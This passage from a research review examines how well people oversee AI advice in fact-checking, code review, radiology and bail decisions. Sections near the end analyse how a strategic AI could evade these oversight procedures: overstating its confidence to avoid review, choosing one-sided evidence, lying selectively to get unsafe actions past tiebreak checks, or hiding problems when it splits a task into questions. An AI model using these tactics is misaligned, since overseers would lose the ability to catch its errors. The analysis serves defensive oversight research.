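Compared with evidence alone, the fuller display gains about 7 points where the AI is right and loses about 19 where it is wrong. If those effects held on easier sentences, the fuller display would be better once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI's own verdict would be more accurate than the assisted person's, and there would be no point in asking the person. The fuller display would therefore be useful only in the narrow range between those two figures. Jain and colleagues later tried using different displays at different levels of confidence, but this didn't improve accuracy.

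The harm from wrong verdicts is much better established than the benefit of evidence. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy dropped where the AI was wrong, and the drop was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023. Since the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group, a gain that strong could appear by chance in up to about one experiment in five, even if no display helped.

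Raters over-relied on the AI despite warnings in several places on the display that its contents could be misleading, and a tutorial on being critical. Higher pay didn't prevent over-reliance either. In separate groups, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right. Among raters without AI help, those offered this bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%). But even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on those sentences than raters without help. All of the displays made raters slower, and bare search results slowed them most.

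The two opposed write-ups, a one-turn version of debate, neither helped nor hurt raters. Raters may have ignored them because together they were twice as long as any other display and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. These raters could also look things up, unlike the judges in the debate experiments, who couldn't read the stories being debated.

People also valued evidence in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), where 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could open the source documents with a click, and they named these as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation. But the study doesn't show that evidence works best alone, because everyone saw the AI's verdict and there was no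 evidence-only group.

Evidence also has to be shown to people directly. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on a chatbot's linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

### What changed as raters gained practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote, this time letting everyone from the earlier rounds take part. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Routing those sentences to these raters raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing them to unassisted people.

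Much of the two-point gain may have come from practice rather than from the evidence, since the unassisted ratings came from the first round, when raters were new to the task. A later wave gives a fairer comparison because the researchers collected assisted and unassisted ratings at the same time. In that wave, routing reached 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who saw evidence.

In that later wave, unassisted raters got 74.1% of the doubtful sentences right, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, got 70.0% right, significantly fewer than unassisted raters.

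Better raters would lose more from the same display because an AI verdict can change someone's answer only when it contradicts them, and the more accurate the rater, the less often a contradicting verdict is right. If the AI's errors were unrelated to the raters', an AI with 60.5% accuracy would be right in 43% of its disagreements with the earlier raters and 35% of its disagreements with the later ones. An overseer who had noticed this change would have given the verdicts less weight, but these raters apparently didn't.

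The researchers didn't assign practice at random, so the people who stayed in the pool may have been better to begin with. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Still, the result suggests that testing a display once isn't enough if it will be used for years.

Practice can also make overseers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so this wasn't a general loosening of standards. The reviewers may have grown complacent, or they may have learned that the agents' code was usually fine. Approval rates can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show which approvals were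 mistakes.

### Nine datasets instead of one

Xu and colleagues tested whether routing works on other kinds of oversight. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including factual questions, long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It was right on 98.3% of one set of trivia questions, so they dropped that set and used the other 1,586 items to study routing.

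The researchers recruited 420 people online and took a majority vote of up to three answers per item. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers set the routing thresholds on 40% of the items and scored the results on the other 952 items. Using separate items avoids the problem with the 0.62 threshold.

On those 952 items, people were right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or four more right answers than the AI alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the result is indistinguishable from no gain.

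A breakdown of the items by who got them right shows why routing achieved so little.

| Who was right | Share of items | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only the people | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 22.2% | 0.52 |

Perfect routing would have sent people the 85 items that only they got right, for a total accuracy of 77.8%. The actual rule sent them nine of these. The AI was least confident about items that neither it nor people got right, where it makes no difference who decides. Its confidence on the 85 was closer to its confidence on the 266 items that only it got right, so a threshold high enough to send people most of the 85 would also have sent them many of the 266.

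A better threshold wouldn't have solved this. Xu and colleagues tried every possible threshold on the scored items themselves, and the best one reached only 69.5%. The single threshold they had set in advance reached 69.2%, so choosing it in hindsight added about 0.3 points. If hindsight added about as much in the fact-checking study, most of the 1.6-point gain from routing there would remain.

### Why the two studies differ

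In both studies the AI was much less accurate when it was unsure, but the studies differed in how well people did on the same items. The figures for people are majority votes. The low-confidence figures for the nine datasets come from the 122 scored items in a subset where the AI was least sure.

| | Fact-checking study | Nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
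| AI, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |

People could usually find the answer by searching the web when the fact-checking AI was unsure, but people without special training usually couldn't solve the chemistry problems and logic puzzles that GPT-5-mini was unsure about.

The set most similar to fact-checking supports this explanation. On 180 factual questions from the FACTS Search benchmark, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This matches the 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found and accounts for three of the four extra right answers in the whole study. Three answers could easily be luck, but a simple search was enough to settle every question in this set that only the people got right.

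Other differences may have contributed. The fact-checking AI was specially trained for its task, and its confidence was based on agreement between its runs, while GPT-5-mini's was self-reported. The fact-checking majority also included more people per item. Participants in the nine-dataset study could consult other AI tools if they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have made their mistakes more like the AI's.

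On the transcripts of possible deception, which are the most relevant to AI safety, the AI's confidence was no more informative than chance (AUROC of about 0.5). Yet these transcripts, about a fifth of the test items, account for 28 of the 85 items that only people got right.

In one set, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out an office task and may be secretly pursuing a harmful one. People tended to notice familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI reviewer was better at detecting sabotage hidden in routine work, such as a wrong payment amount. In another set, people noticed when a tutor was trying to get a researcher's email address, and the AI reviewer detected suspicious links. An organisation could try routing cases to people or the AI by type of threat instead of by confidence. But the researchers found these patterns after seeing the answers, so they need testing on new transcripts.

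The potential gain on SHADE-Arena is also smaller than it looks. People were right on 42% of its transcripts and the AI on 58%, and always choosing the correct one when they disagreed would have given 80%. But on a yes-or-no question, one side is right in every disagreement, so choosing this way between two random guessers would give 75%. And since about two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, calling every transcript suspicious would have been more accurate than either the people or the AI.

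### Suggestions and subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the items where the AI was least confident. In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on the 122 scored items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone got 37.7%. With this help, people did about as well as if they had always copied the AI's top answer.

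About two thirds of the improvement came from the 46 items the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

The researchers call this over-reliance, but it isn't by the fact-checking study's measure, because help didn't lower people's accuracy on the items the AI got wrong. However, these people were right only 19% of the time, so they could follow a lot of bad advice without getting much worse. The result therefore doesn't show that the same display would be safe for an expert.

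In another condition, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, asked people for help with the rest, and combined the results into a final answer. This helped with factual questions that require several linked lookups, but it failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one transcript, an AI tutor tries to get a gardener to click a malicious link. The AI broke the conversation into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, but didn't ask whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

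Seventeen transcripts are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. The cause of the failures is more worrying, because an AI that decides which questions reach the overseer can hide a problem without giving false advice. This happened by accident here, and a prompt that keeps the original question in view might prevent it, but an AI with its own aims could do it deliberately.

### AI critics for code

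In code review, AI advice is usually a comment on a particular line, which the overseer can check. The best-known early experiment is in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to critique code from ChatGPT. Contractors had planted subtle bugs in some of the code, so the researchers knew which bugs a good critique should include.

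CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors who spent around 50 minutes on each review, but it also flagged bugs that didn't exist. When contractors edited its critiques, they mostly kept or deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited reviews were more thorough than contractors' unaided reviews. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own critiques and flagged fewer nonexistent bugs than those did.

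Whether this counts as complementarity depends on the measure. The teams, in which the critic searched for problems and a person filtered its complaints, found no more problems than the critic alone. But when the researchers adjusted the critic to be more cautious or more thorough, no setting made it as thorough as the teams at the same rate of false complaints.

The experiment used short pieces of code with mostly artificial bugs. OpenAI's later reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, can read a whole project and run the code. Its designers accept that it will miss some bugs so that it raises fewer false alarms. In their formula, a comment is worth making when

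chance it is right × cost saved > cost of checking it + chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes 5 more. The reviewer should then comment whenever it is at least 23% sure. For a bug that would do a hundred times as much damage, the reviewer should comment even when it is less than 1% sure.

The argument for a cautious AI reviewer is that people stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the first versions of a review bot were "super noisy" and so people were going to ignore it. But a reviewer designed to comment less will also leave some real bugs unreported, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

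At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers in a sample of 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, a lower share than for human reviewers. These figures measure different things, and neither shows how often people were right to accept or ignore the advice.

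The same underlying model now writes much of the code and reviews it, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues check for this by comparing how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes. The rate is 46% for code the model wrote and 53% for code people wrote, and they take the similarity as a sign that the reviewer is still effective. But neither figure includes bugs that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing, because those bugs produce no comments.

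By April 2026 OpenAI had let an AI take over some of the approvals, so a person no longer weighs advice on those actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether a coding agent may take an action outside its restricted environment. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and the separate agent approves about 99% of the actions it reviews.

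Nobody seems to have tested the evidence-only display on code. One question that *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists for future research is which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written code.

### No advisor that means to mislead

In all these experiments the AI advisor was trying to be right, even when the material people were judging was deceptive, as with the planted bugs and the transcripts of scheming assistants. The results therefore provide little evidence about strategic advisors, which could exploit both of the methods that did best in the fact-checking study.

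Confidence routing lets the advisor influence which of its verdicts people see. GPT-5-mini stated its own confidence, so a dishonest model in its place could keep a false verdict from human review by claiming to be certain. Measuring agreement across 50 runs is only a partial defence, because a model that told the same lie in every run would show perfect agreement. People would also have to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases carefully, since the fact-checking raters were wrong more often than the AI on those cases.

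With evidence-only assistance, raters don't see the advisor's verdict, but the advisor still chooses which evidence they see. The software in the fact-checking study guaranteed that every quote was real but couldn't guarantee that the quotes were representative, so a strategic advisor could mislead raters with genuine quotes that all favour one side. Raters who also did their own searches might notice, but the experiment didn't test this.

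As in the estimation games, problems were far more common than they would be in most real oversight. About two thirds of the deception transcripts were deceptive, and the participants knew they were looking for suspicious behaviour.

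## Pooled data on which procedures beat both human and AI

The fact-checking study found a clear gain from combining people with an AI, but the nine-dataset study found almost none. To see which result is more typical, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together.

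The pooled results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, so that experiments with different scoring scales can be compared. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

The comparison with the better member depended heavily on who that was and on the type of task.

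| Experiments | Combination compared with the better member |
|---|---|
| All 370 comparisons | −0.23 |
| Human more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than the human | −0.54 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Their example is an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%.

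The people judging hotel reviews could have reached 69% without being able to tell right advice from wrong, by accepting a random 78% of the advice that contradicted them. The people classifying birds could not have reached 90% by accepting advice at random, whatever share they accepted, so they must have been able to tell when the AI was right.

A general habit of discounting advice could also explain the losses when the AI is better, but not the gains when the human is better, because someone who ignores all advice is only as accurate as they are alone.

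In more than 95% of these combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The average of −0.23 therefore mainly reflects the effect of giving people advice, and is weak evidence about other ways of combining people and AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

### Newer models and feedback

The same researchers have since built a self-updating version in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results for generative AI as of October 2026, based on 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

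Most of the new experiments never tested the AI alone, so the second figure comes from only 54 of them. Leaving out eight unusual experiments changes that figure to −0.20, so it isn't good evidence that combinations have got worse since 2023. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

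*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven clinical case studies. People facing a much stronger AI correct it less, so the combination loses its advantage, which the paper calls a "dominance trap".

Lack of feedback may explain part of the poor record. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the combined result was −0.31 when participants received explanations without feedback and +0.30 when they received both. The second figure comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the papers varied feedback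 while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

### A tiebreaker who hasn't seen the AI's answer

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that gives nobody any advice:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that verdict is final.

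If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, then

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term is the chance that the first person and the AI are both right. The other two are the chances that only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, the procedure is right 88% of the time, compared with about 80% for a typical person advised by an AI.

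The procedure overrules the AI only when both people independently disagree with it. It therefore beats the AI alone when two people's agreement is stronger evidence than the AI's verdict, which means

a / (1 − a) < [h / (1 − h)]²

If people are right 75% of the time, their odds of being right are 3 to 1. Squaring those odds gives 9 to 1, so the procedure beats any AI that is right less than 90% of the time. If people are right only 60% of the time, the procedure beats only AIs that are right less than about 69% of the time. It beats a single unaided person whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

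Berger and colleagues tested it on ten published datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks were diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, predicting rearrest, and judging deepfake videos, news headlines and three kinds of online review. Each dataset included judgments people made with and without AI advice. The researchers simulated tiebreak teams by pairing the unaided judgments in every possible way.

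The tiebreak procedure was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but more than 60% of the cases came from the rearrest dataset, where the gain was 5.8. Counting each dataset equally gives a gain of about 3.4 points. In four of the ten datasets, the difference could be due to chance.

### Where the gain comes from

The two procedures differ only in how they settle disagreements. Tiebreakers sided with the AI more often than advised people did when it was right (71% versus 34%), but rejected its answer less often when it was wrong (47% versus 80%).

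The first person and the AI disagreed on about 34 cases in 100, averaged over the datasets. The AI was right on 21 of those and the person on 13. The table applies the pooled rates to those cases.

| How the disagreement is settled | Right when the AI is right (21) | Right when the AI is wrong (13) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's verdict stands | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| First person sees the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
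| Second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| AI's verdict stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Tiebreakers settle more disagreements correctly than advised people, but no more than a rule that always sides with the AI.

Tiebreakers are also hardly better than advised people at telling when the AI is right. Their advice discrimination (d′) works out at 0.48, against 0.43 for advised people. Acceptance bias (c) differs much more, at 0.63 for advised people and −0.31 for tiebreakers, who lean towards the AI's side. If advised people accepted advice as readily as tiebreakers side with the AI, they would gain about nine tenths as much as tiebreakers do, even with no improvement in discrimination.

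Berger and colleagues put more emphasis on people's weak discrimination, and better discrimination would certainly help advised people. The tiebreak procedure doesn't improve discrimination, but it changes how often the AI's answer prevails without anyone having to change their habits. This is useful because people in the dots experiments kept discounting advice even after seeing accurate figures on their advisors.

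The 47% also shows that the errors weren't independent. If they had been, tiebreakers would have been equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. But the cases the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too. With the observed rates, the procedure's accuracy in the earlier example falls from 88% to 84%, just below the AI's 85%.

### Against the AI alone

The tiebreak procedure reduced the gap in datasets where advised people did worse than the AI, and increased their lead in datasets where they did better.

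A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), reports less favourable results from applying the procedure to six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The procedure was consistently less accurate than the AI alone, but it beat a majority vote of three people in every dataset, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

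The case for the procedure is therefore strongest when the law or an organisation's own rules forbid leaving the decision to an AI. The procedure is then usually more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice.

In the ten datasets, the procedure sent between 20% and 49% of cases to a second person, while the advised approach used one person throughout. Some of the gain may come from this extra work. A fairer test would spend the same money on a second advised person for difficult cases.

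An organisation can reserve its most accurate people for breaking ties. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, teams whose tiebreaker came from the most accurate third beat advised people by 6 to 17 points, with the largest gain when the first person was weak. Teams whose tiebreaker came from the least accurate third did 1 to 3 points worse than advised people. These differences are probably overestimated, because the researchers ranked people on the same judgments they then used to break ties, so someone who happened to do well on those cases would look like a good tiebreaker.

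The procedure fails when people are close to guessing. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 variations in which some participants saw an explanation along with the AI's advice. The tiebreak procedure was more accurate than these participants in 11 variations, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a set of hotel reviews where unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tiebreaker who is nearly guessing rejects almost half of the AI's correct verdicts, and the formula gives the procedure an accuracy of only 70%.

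### Combining answers by confidence

Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule using only the overall accuracies of a human and an AI generally can't beat both. The tiebreak procedure adds information by paying for a third judgment. But the human and the AI can often supply more information themselves. A statistical rule can use how confident each of them is about a given case.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, do this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes is true. Confidence in option A counts as a positive number and confidence in option B as a negative one. The rule then calculates

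s = b₀ + b₁ × person's signed confidence + b₂ × AI's signed confidence

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose b₀ is 0, the person's weight is 1 and the AI's is 2. If the person favours A with confidence 0.9 and the AI favours B with confidence 0.3, s is 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the probability of A is 57%. A is more likely than B, despite the person's lower weight, because the person is three times as confident as the AI.

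This resembles adding log-odds, except that the rule learns its weights from past cases. It can therefore give less weight to someone who always overstates their confidence, and it counts shared evidence less than a rule that assumes independence would.

In the main test, neuroscientists saw two versions of a research abstract, one real and one with altered results, and picked the one they thought was real. Three versions of Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, did the same task. The researchers took each model's choice to be the abstract with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and used the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts as the model's confidence.

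The models were more accurate than the experts. Even so, adding an expert's judgment improved every model and every combination of models. Without the confidence ratings, adding a person didn't always help. The experts' confidence carried real information, since they were right 82% of the time when their confidence was high and 63% when it was low. (Yáñez and colleagues call this calibration, but it is closer to resolution.)

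In a second test, with distorted photographs, adding a person again helped every team of image classifiers. The confidence ratings made no difference, so averaging judgments with different mistakes was apparently enough to produce the improvement.

Both tests overstate the significance of their results because they treat the teams as independent data points, even though all the teams share the same human judgments. The researchers also chose weaker models and easier abstracts to keep the people and the models fairly close in accuracy. They warn that a person might have nothing to add to a vastly superior AI.

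The main practical requirement for fitting the weights is a set of past cases with known answers, along with the human and AI verdicts and confidence for each. In the neuroscience task, Yáñez and colleagues predicted each case from 494 to 501 judgments on the other 99 cases. An organisation would also need to refit the weights whenever it changed the AI, because a new model may express confidence differently.

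### When to take the weighting out of people's hands

With the tiebreak procedure, fitted weights or confidence routing, people don't have to decide how much to trust the AI. The tiebreak procedure needs no past data, but it does need a second person who is clearly better than chance. Fitted weights need only one person per case, plus a few hundred past judgments with known answers. Routing needs an AI whose confidence drops on cases that people can solve.

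These procedures help most when the AI is more accurate than the people and the people reject too much of its advice, as in most of the ten datasets. They can do harm when people are good at recognising the AI's mistakes. In the bird task, people with advice reached 90% accuracy. For the same human and AI accuracies, the tiebreak formula gives 88%, even though it assumes independent errors and the procedure requires a second person.

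Another reason to let people decide is that an AI may be able to point to evidence. If it finds the line of code that fails, a tiebreaker who never sees that line may miss the bug. An organisation could show both people the evidence but hide the AI's verdict, as the best display in the fact-checking study did. However, their judgments would then no longer be independent of the AI, and nobody has tested this combination.

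### If the AI is persuasive or wrong on purpose

The AIs in these datasets made honest mistakes, so what follows is inference from the pooled rates.

A tiebreaker never sees the AI's arguments, so even a persuasive AI gets only one vote. But when a human and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its verdict only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. A tiebreaker would protect better against wrong verdicts only if a persuasive AI pushed the rejection rate among advised people below 47%.

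The tiebreak procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences held, the procedure would be more accurate overall as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. A strategic AI could easily be right that often on routine cases but not on the few that matter to it.

Such an AI can get an unsafe action approved without persuading anyone, because its false "safe" verdict goes through if either person also judges the action safe. Suppose people miss a quarter of unsafe actions and their errors are independent. One person working alone lets through 25% of unsafe actions, but the tiebreak procedure lets through 44% if the AI calls all of them safe. The AI could do even better by lying only about the kinds of action that people often misjudge.

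The companion paper describes a setting that would remove this weakness. The paper uses it to balance false alarms against missed cases by changing how readily the AI flags something. At one extreme, the AI flags everything, so a case passes only if both people clear it. In the example, using this extreme for high-stakes actions would let through only about 6% of unsafe ones, regardless of the AI's actual assessment. It would also block 44% of safe actions if people wrongly reject a quarter of those.

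Keeping the two people apart gives no protection if the output they are judging is deceptive, because a misleading plan can fool both of them in the same way.

Fitted weights have a different weakness, because they depend on the AI's confidence meaning the same thing in new cases as it did in past ones. An AI that had been honest so far could claim extreme confidence in one lie and outweigh the person's judgment. A cap on how much its confidence can count would limit the damage.

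### Simulated teams and older models

The tiebreaker judgments in the ten datasets came from people who thought they were judging ordinary cases. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might be more careful. The person who judges first might take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Only a live trial can measure these effects.

The AIs were also weak by current standards. They included simple statistical models for rearrest and hotel reviews, older image classifiers, and ChatGPT 3.5 for news headlines. Their accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%.

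If a much better AI were right 97% of the time, people were still right 75% of the time, and errors were independent, the tiebreak procedure would reach 93% accuracy. People who took the AI's advice at the pooled rates would reach 83%. The procedure's lead over advised people would therefore grow, but it would fall four points behind the AI alone. People may accept more advice from an AI they know to be that good, which would shrink the procedure's lead over them.

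## Evidence from professionals working with AI advice

Most of the experiments so far used students or online recruits, who lost little by being wrong. Professionals such as radiologists, judges and software developers know more about their tasks, but they are also busier, and other people may blame them for mistakes.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays of past patients, using software much like their own. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each disease. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and lab results, which the AI did not receive. Five experienced chest specialists also judged every case, and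 the researchers treated their average opinion as the correct answer.

The AI separated diseased from healthy patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUROC of 0.85. Combining its judgments well with the radiologists' would have raised that to 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

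An 18% shift corresponds roughly to a weight of 0.18, about half the laboratory average. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because most of these radiologists never read the same X-ray both with and without the AI.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a disease a very low probability, and worse when it gave a probability somewhere in the middle. It helped radiologists who had been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that the patient was healthy. A chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

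### Counting the same X-ray twice

Another 68 of the radiologists did read the same cases both ways, which let the researchers estimate how they combined the AI's evidence with their own. In the version that fitted best,

log-odds of final estimate = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds of own estimate

A radiologist who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction would give both terms a weight of 1, and would count only what the prediction added to their reading. The radiologists gave the AI far too little weight, but they also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the X-ray they had just read.

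Suppose 15% of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint patch and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI says 30%. The AI's figure looks like evidence of disease because it is twice the usual rate. If the radiologist treated it as independent and gave it full weight, she would go up to 62%, higher than either estimate. With the weights above, she goes up to 47%. But if the AI based its estimate on the same patch, its 30% is no reason to go above 40%.

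Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting the AI can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up better off. Double counting can explain it. They sorted the readings by how the adjustment implied by double counting compared with the correct adjustment.

| Adjustment implied by double counting | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
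|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than the correct one | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

These effects almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. Simply persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would be risky, because it would push them further in the wrong direction on more than a fifth of readings. In the dots experiments, where the advisor's errors were independent of the participant's, advice helped people even though they discounted it.

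The equation is less certain than the flat average result because the researchers had to estimate what a perfect combiner would have concluded, and they hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis.

The radiologists also differed a lot. With the AI, 48% improved, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a re-analysis of their data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), which found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

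### Dividing the cases

The researchers then used the AI's probability to calculate who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This is confidence routing with a third option. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, showing the radiologist the prediction was rarely the best choice. When the AI was confident that the disease was absent, its advice improved the radiologists' estimates, but the AI alone was still more accurate. When the AI was unsure, the radiologists did better without its advice.

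If missing a disease is harmful enough, the best division of cases between radiologists and the AI sends 51% to radiologists, most of them without the AI's prediction. This leads to fewer serious mistakes than having radiologists read every case, and saves about half their time.

Nobody has tried this division in a hospital. A radiologist who received only the cases that were difficult for the AI might read them differently. The calculation also covers one disease at a time, whereas a radiologist may have to look at the X-ray anyway for another disease. The AI was a research system from 2019, and a different one could change the result.

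The AI's errors in that experiment were all genuine. In a 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately gave radiologists some wrong suggestions and told them these came from an AI. Accuracy on those images dropped sharply at every level of experience, though least among the most experienced radiologists. Radiologists can therefore give an AI's advice too little weight on average and still make serious mistakes by following it.

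### An AI in daily hospital use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists, whose decisions affected real patients, and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

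Over the whole period, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. This difference could arise even if they trusted both kinds of finding equally. Suppose one scan in ten shows an embolism, and the AI and the radiologist are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors. A radiologist who never saw the AI's answers would still agree with 94% of its negative findings and only 66% of its positive ones, because most scans are clear.

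The fall in rejections is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. As with the code reviewers who approved more as they gained experience, the radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become complacent. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled during the study, which may have made them less willing to spend time disputing a flag, although diagnosis speed stayed about the same. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy because it depends on much besides the scan. To find out whether the radiologists had become too trusting, specialists could re-read a random sample of accepted and rejected flags without seeing the AI's answer.

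Individual habits varied widely here too. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

### Judges who can overrule a risk score

In many US courts, an algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge can overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges in one city made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it.

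In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. In this report's terms, those judges had almost no advice discrimination. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The researchers found suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking recent events. This fits the radiology result, where the information that helped was the clinical history, which the AI hadn't seen.

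### When nobody sees the outcome

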